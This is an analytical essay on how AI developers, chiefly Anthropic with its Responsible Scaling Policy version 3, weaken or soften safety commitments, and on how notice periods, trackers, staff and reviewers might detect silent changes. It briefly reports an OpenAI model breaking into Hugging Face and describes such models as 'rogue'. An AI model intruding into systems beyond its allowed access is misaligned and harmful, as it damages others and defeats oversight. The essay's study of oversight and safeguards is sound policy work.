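Anthropic published version 3 of its policy on 24 February 2026, and it took effect that day. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3 removed this language.

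It also turned some of Anthropic's future obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including a level of security intended to stop governments from stealing model weights. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't do the same. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

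In version 3, Anthropic withdrew a promise about models it hadn't built yet. This counts as a relaxation because it lowered a published requirement. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. Nobody could therefore point to a dangerous request that its current model had started answering, whereas Developer A's customers notice within hours that a filter has gone.

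### Anthropic's case

In the post announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. One was that its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence like this wasn't persuasive enough.

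Anthropic also argued that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company couldn't meet the strictest requirements. It supported the last point by citing RAND, a research institute, which had described its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argued, in Williams and Freund's summary, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. This could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky acknowledged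 that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

This justification is much fuller than the boilerplate British companies often give under comply or explain. Anthropic admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and said which ones. The part about competitors is weaker and cites no specific rival, dangerous model or missing safeguard. The announcement also gives rivals some credit, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's and that some companies had built filters against bioweapons requests. An outsider can check the quotation from RAND but can't disprove the claim that others would race ahead if Anthropic stopped, because it is a prediction about something that hasn't happened. It is therefore hard to tell whether the justification for version 3 is a pretext.

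### The objections

Some critics thought Anthropic had misled them. The old policy had an exception for competitors' conduct, but it was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Others argue that the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Both complaints are about Anthropic's trustworthiness more than the level of protection, and a reputational bond depends on complaints of this kind.

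Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The old commitment discouraged such releases, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted heavy public scrutiny and possibly a response from regulators. A pause would also have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Under version 3, Anthropic could publish a report saying that the risk was too high and release the model anyway, and they doubted that such a report would have the same effect.

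They also think Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required its board to sign off before it released models above a certain level. If the real problem is that developers can't hold back alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on the exception has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk even when that isn't true. This argument defends version 3, and it is also a good argument against rival-conditional clauses.

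Anthropic could instead have published version 3 with a starting date a month or two later. It said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher capability levels, so it apparently wasn't responding to an emergency. The threshold for AI research is the main reason to doubt that it had time to spare.

A delay would have been useful, because readers found problems. On 2 April, 37 days after version 3 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.1 and credited readers with noticing two unclear passages. One defined the AI research threshold, and the other concerned pausing, where Anthropic now stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Williams and Freund, who specialise in these policies, revised their post on 17 March to include a commitment they hadn't covered. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic could have clarified both passages before anyone had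 to rely on them.

Version 3.2, released on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic was grading its own work, though Anthropic didn't say the complaint had prompted the change. None of the updates up to version 3.3 on 26 May restored the promise to pause. In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, which shows that a company can hold back without having promised to.

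Version 3 also created something close to a duty to give reasons. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining why it decided to go ahead with its models. If the decision depends partly on a claim about marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Staff with regular clearance can read it unredacted. A similar rule at Developer A would show the managers' claim about Developer B to the engineers who knew it was false.

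### What it cost Anthropic

No resignation, cancelled contract or official penalty has been clearly tied to version 3. Some consequences would not be publicly visible, such as a researcher deciding not to apply for a job. But if the change had driven away major customers or a large part of the staff, that would probably have become known.

Regulators had little to enforce because the policy is voluntary and Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law. The US Commerce Department did order Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release in June 2026, but it was responding to the model's capabilities, not to a broken commitment. The order cited national security under export-control rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

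Anthropic reported a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and over $30 billion on 6 April. It released Version 3 on 24 February. The growth makes a collapse in demand very unlikely, but it is almost no evidence for or against a smaller loss.

Suppose version 3 had cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue by April. Without the change, its run rate would have been about $31.6 billion instead of $30 billion, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference. At the average growth rate over those 53 days, about 1.4% a day, Anthropic would have made up the loss in less than four days. But $1.6 billion a year is about eight times the $200 million premium that makes up Developer A's whole reputational bond, so a penalty large enough to deter A could easily go unnoticed in these figures.

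Other events also affected how people saw the company. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Some customers' admiration for this may have outweighed any disappointment about version 3. To isolate the effect of the policy change, researchers would need data such as surveys of customers before and after it, or cancellation figures for customers who knew about it and those who didn't.

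The revenue growth also isn't evidence of what would happen to a company caught lying, because nobody had shown that Anthropic's reasons were false.

### The July 2026 study

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on US public radio that the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. It described the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had already covered. The two reports don't independently confirm each other, because WBUR's was an interview with a correspondent from Axios, a news site.

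For the index, the Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and whistleblower protection. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged the grades.

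No company scored above a C+. The finding that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause combines several complaints from the reviewers. They objected to version 3 of Anthropic's policy and to OpenAI's clause about rivals. They also thought Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies write about themselves. Its finding is also the judgement of experts who read the documents, and a different panel might have counted OpenAI's rewrite as an improvement, as ailabwatch did. The word "quietly" is an unfair description of version 3, which came with a long public explanation. It better describes how Anthropic changed the footnote in May 2025.

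The study doesn't show that any of the four companies accused a competitor of lacking safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute's discussion of their frameworks gives no case in which a company named a rival as its reason for weakening a commitment. The reviewers seem to use "competitor-contingent conditions" in the summary to mean that several policies now depend on what competitors do in general. One reviewer thought this applied to all the developers and warned that it encourages a collective race to the bottom.

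The grades are a small test of how a well-informed audience punishes a retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first in the safety frameworks category with a B-, and its overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition at C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, despite its own backsliding. The reviewers were grading much more than one promise, so they understandably gave credit for other things. Customers and employees also judge a company on many things, so a weakened pledge may not count for much in their overall opinion either.

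### Whether others followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. At first sight, the dates fit that fear. Meta published a new framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3, and Google DeepMind updated its framework ten days later.

There are several reasons to doubt that this was a cascade. OpenAI had added its clause ten months before version 3, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind's framework was already partly conditional on other organisations' behaviour. Approaching deadlines under American and European law gave every large developer a reason to revise its documents that spring. Both updates also added protections. Google DeepMind extended its coverage of manipulation and internally used models, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

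On the other hand, these companies clearly copy one another. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a few months. It would be strange if companies copied only the changes that increase safety. A company that followed Anthropic's example in 2026 would also have had no need to say so.

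Meta's internal drafts could show whether Anthropic's announcement caused Meta to drop its pledge to pause. If the pledge had already gone from the drafts before 24 February, the announcement didn't cause the change. If it disappeared in March, after a meeting about version 3, the announcement probably did. Without such records, the sequence of dates is weak evidence, because it would look much the same if all four companies had responded independently to the same commercial pressure.

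Version 3 also contains a clause that could in principle produce the reverse of a cascade, with one developer's improvement leading to others. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using more effective protections, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This promise depends on the same difficult judgement about a rival's safeguards, but a mistake here would only make Anthropic more careful than necessary.

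### Two announcements made in advance

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI explained that models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described in the framework, which mostly dated back to 2023. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening that included stronger monitoring, safeguards earlier in development and more computing power for understanding how its models reason.

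OpenAI announced that it would change its safety framework, but did not say how or when. It published no draft, so nobody could object to specific wording. Two weeks later, on 1 September, it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra. In November it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical "under its safety framework", in the words of CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That phrase could refer to either the old framework or a new one.

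There was also some doubt about who would carry out the rules. The Financial Times reported that August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could not read the text of the stricter rules, so they had only a promise and a disputed report from which to judge whether OpenAI was tightening or loosening its safeguards.

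Anthropic gave much better notice when it changed its usage policy, the rules its customers have to follow. It published the new wording on 8 October 2026 and said it would apply from 12 November, so anyone who disliked the changes had 35 days to complain, adapt or leave. The change that got attention was a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models, which the company will enforce mainly by letting a model end the conversation. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mocked the rule.

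The usage policy change put a new duty on customers, so it wasn't a relaxation, and companies have an obvious reason to warn customers before holding them to a new rule. When Anthropic weakened its own duties in February, most of the people with an interest in the old rule were members of the public, who had no contract with the company. Still, the usage policy shows that a frontier developer can publish exact wording and a starting date five weeks ahead. Giving 35 days' notice would cost Developer A $175 million, and it would be ten days less than the 45 Developer B needs to build its safeguard.

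Sometimes the public learns of a change only after it has taken effect. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on how staff can report violations, which it had released internally in February. The delay did little harm because the revision expanded the reporting channels, but it is another sign that publishing changes before they take effect is not yet standard practice.

The table treats the date on a document as its starting date where the developer gave no other.

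| Change | Made public | Took effect | Days of notice | Did it weaken a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 15 October 2024 | 0 | Partly: less frequent tests and a wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 0 | Partly: it dropped persuasion and added the clause about rivals |
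| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 0 | Yes: it excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 0 | Yes: it dropped the implied promise to pause |
| Anthropic, policy on reporting violations | 24 March 2026 | February 2026, internally | None: public at least 24 days afterwards | No: it expanded reporting channels |
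| OpenAI, rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | 18 August 2026, without a text | Not by 1 September 2026 | At least 14, with no date given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, usage policy | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 35 | No: it added a rule for customers |

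## Silent changes and vaguer promises as ways round the duty to declare

Every change in that table became public because the developer published it. A developer that has to announce a relaxation, face criticism and then wait 60 days may prefer to publish nothing.

Suppose Developer B really has no safeguard, so Developer A could honestly invoke its clause. A could also switch off its own safeguard without telling anyone. It would earn the full $600 million and face no criticism unless somebody noticed. If somebody did, suppose A would lose $3 billion, which is the $2 billion for an exposed pretext plus another $1 billion for hiding the change. If *q* is the chance of detection, A expects to make

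$600 million − *q* × $3 billion.

Without a notice period, A nets $500 million by declaring, so it prefers to declare once *q* is above $100 million ÷ $3 billion, or about 3.3%. With 60 days' notice, A nets only $200 million by declaring, so it prefers to declare only once *q* is above $400 million ÷ $3 billion, or about 13.3%.

| Notice | Honest A's net gain from declaring | Detection needed if concealment costs $3 billion | Detection needed if concealment costs $1 billion |
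|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 3.3% | 10% |
| 30 days | $350 million | 8.3% | 25% |
| 60 days | $200 million | 13.3% | 40% |
| 90 days | $50 million | 18.3% | 55% |

A longer notice period therefore requires better detection. The last column may be more realistic, because customers and investors seem to punish companies very little for harm to third parties.

A is harder to stop if it is dishonest. With 60 days' notice and a 10% chance that a pretext is exposed, A gains nothing by declaring one. But if a silent change also has only a 10% chance of detection, A can expect to make $300 million by saying nothing. Concealment stops being profitable only when the chance of detection reaches 20%. Below that, the notice rule may just lead A to relax its safeguards in secret.

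If A conceals the relaxation, B also has no accusation to respond to. The effect on a cascade is less clear. Developer C can't cite a relaxation it doesn't know about, but its engineers are more likely than the public to notice that A's filter is gone, and C could quietly match it.

### Weakening a safeguard and leaving the text alone

How much outsiders can see depends on the safeguard. If A loosens a filter, anyone who sends the same requests every week will get more of them answered. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals this way across more than 400 social issues. They applied it to models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found evidence that it could detect policy changes the companies hadn't announced. Tracking refusals of requests about pathogens would be harder,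 because A might reasonably ban the testers' accounts.

Tests like these would reveal nothing if A cut the team that reviews suspicious accounts.

The closest documented examples concern testing rather than safeguards. In its first framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its results and that it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. According to ailabwatch, OpenAI ignored both promises while they were still in the framework.

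### Moving the threshold

A developer can also raise the capability level that triggers a safeguard. Outsiders can see this if the developer publishes the new wording, but may struggle to tell how much it matters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, revised the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. The revision excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace but AI systems doing research kept it steady, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, even though the pace would be twice what it would have been without them.

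Anthropic said that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. This definition is reasonable, but it could also postpone some of Anthropic's duties, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that require outside review of its risk reports.

### Calling a relaxation a clarification

Developers do need to clarify their policies, and a reader often has to compare the old and new wording closely to tell whether a clarification weakens anything.

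In March 2025, Anthropic summarised version 2.1 of its policy as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds required stronger safeguards. The summary didn't mention that the new version also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped promise when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, and later added that a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's page did discuss it. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

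Anthropic used the word again in July 2026 for a change to its plans for Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had planned to update the public copy within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but now counts the 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the new text, whether internally or to the public. If deployment comes four months after the internal update, the public could wait about seven months instead of three.

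### Deciding that the model falls below the threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by not putting them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied any violation and called its framework's wording ambiguous. The company said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

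OpenAI has a point about the wording, since ailabwatch had written in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, that it was unclear whether these safeguards applied without long-range autonomy. But OpenAI could have settled the question at any time in those ten months, and it waited until the report on the model that benefited from the answer.

The judgement about autonomy is harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

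OpenAI also handled uncertainty in opposite ways within one release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated any. Outsiders could test the released model themselves, but they couldn't see the internal discussion that decided the matter. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face that July, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

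In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to judge that its models fell below the old policy's higher thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

### Who might notice

Changes to a policy's text are the easiest to catch. For most updates since May 2025, Anthropic has published a redline, a copy that marks the changed words. The changelog at the back of the policy is more informative than the summaries on the website. Anthropic says there, for example, that it excluded more insiders from its security standard in 2025 because people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it.

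Independent trackers protect against a developer that edits a page without logging the change. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has recorded 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025. It focuses on how companies regulate the use of their products, but a tracker could copy safety frameworks just as easily. A tracker could also publish how much notice each company gives of changes. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* records that TikTok gave 30 days' notice of new community guidelines but 24 days' notice of a change to its privacy policy. But these projects can be fragile. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that volunteers took over from a university project, covered 48 services until tracking ended in December 2025.

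Trackers can't detect a change if the policy's text stays the same, so that task falls largely to staff. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises to protect them from retaliation. It must update its board on these reports every quarter, but can choose whether to tell the public about serious ones. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In California, staff can also go to the attorney general.

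These protections work best when the rule is clear. An engineer who sees A drop a filter it promised to keep can report a violation. But if A promised only "appropriate monitoring", the engineer has a disagreement with the managers about what is appropriate.

Fewer of Anthropic's staff can now check its full risk reports against what they know. Version 3.4 requires it to share completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously had to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. The rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, which are understandable reasons, but an engineer who knows about a weakened safeguard may not be among those who see the full reports.

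Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports get a nearly complete copy and must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company must commission a review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Karnofsky concedes the threshold should ideally be lower, and wrote in February that Anthropic was aiming for regular reviews much sooner. A reviewer can criticise the report's reasoning, but could easily miss a weakened safeguard the report didn't mention.

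The reports may also come too late. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as its latest report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. With six months between reports, A could relax its safeguards the day after one report and earn the whole $600 million before the next. Even so, having to explain a change later seems to have some effect. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic considered changing its filters, people often pointed out that they would have to explain why in the next update.

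Suppose that outside testers, staff and reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of noticing that A has removed a filter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, just enough to support 60 days' notice. Testers can't see A's monitoring software, so the chance that anyone notices its removal is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, which supports 30 days but not 60. A regulator that wants a long notice period for hidden safeguards would probably need inspectors with access to A's systems.

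### Promising less

A developer can avoid having to choose between declaring a change and concealing it by making a promise so vague that the change wouldn't break it. Under a firm promise with 60 days' notice, A earns $200 million from an honest relaxation instead of $600 million. Suppose firm wording brings A an extra $100 million of business a year, and A expects to need the exception once every three years. Over those three years A gains $300 million from the firm promise and loses $400 million, so it would prefer a vague one.

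Karnofsky comes close to describing this incentive. He always expected Anthropic to revise its first policy, and was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable. He writes that if he had seen changes that way, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start.

Anthropic's wording became softer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a "public commitment", while version 3 has a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and grades its own progress. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious because it can't execute it.

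### Eight months of public goals

Anthropic moves a goal to a public archive once it has completed or meaningfully modified it. By 19 October 2026, the archive covered five goals that Anthropic had set in February:

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways round its weapons filters as well as its outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Write an internal report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
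| Start ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as met by 2 April; the next milestone slipped from 15 May to 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met by 8 July; two new policy goals followed in October |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July and retired on 19 October |

The goal on weapons filters is the best example of this approach working. Anthropic stated beforehand what would count as success, then compared its automated system with the best human submissions in 24 tests. The system won 23 and tied one. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the fuller account it promised, so outsiders can't check the result, but they can see what the company claims to have achieved.

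Anthropic did worse on the Constitution goal. It had said it would regularly check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. That may be sensible, although a check for rare problems will usually find nothing even when it is useful. Anthropic didn't say when the routine checks stopped. It also admitted testing its arguments about its models' alignment less extensively than it had intended.

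Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after its deadline, which left the roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas. Critics can still cite the roadmap's statement that Anthropic expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, possibly in early 2027.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise not to weaken goals it can't meet. It said it delayed the security milestone to put resources into broader improvements with greater safety benefits. This may well be true, but a company can nearly always describe a goal it couldn't reach as one it chose to postpone.

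### Whether soft goals are better than broken promises

The case for flexible goals is that people work harder towards targets they can reach, and assess risk more honestly when a bad result doesn't force a drastic response. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders publicly backed a goal, and that the prospect of embarrassment is still a strong incentive. A firm promise can also mislead people. In a comment under his post, a critic recalls Anthropic employees saying that the company would secure its models against state-backed hackers or pause. The critic thought this level of security was unachievable and expected Anthropic to change the standard before it had to meet it. Karnofsky also sees no plausible way of meeting it in time without something like a pause.

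ailabwatch makes a similar point about OpenAI, which replaced the ignored promise of independent audits with a promise to use outside reviewers when it thinks they are warranted. The blog called the new wording "weaker but more honest".

One objection to soft commitments is that a developer can meet all of them and still do almost anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text requires the roadmap or the risk reports to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' documents and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. The critic who commented on his post regards the switch from the old policy as a broken promise, because employees had said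 more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding.

The archive suggests that a goal's precision matters at least as much as its firmness. The filter goal was voluntary, but anyone could tell what counted as meeting it. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is firmer, but an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it. But a precise voluntary goal still gives A no reason to keep its safeguard when $600 million is at stake.

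A declaration rule could require A to publish a list of the safeguards it is running and to give notice before weakening any of them, whatever its framework promises. A would then gain nothing by softening its framework, but it could still try to keep the list vague, and someone would have to check that the list was true.
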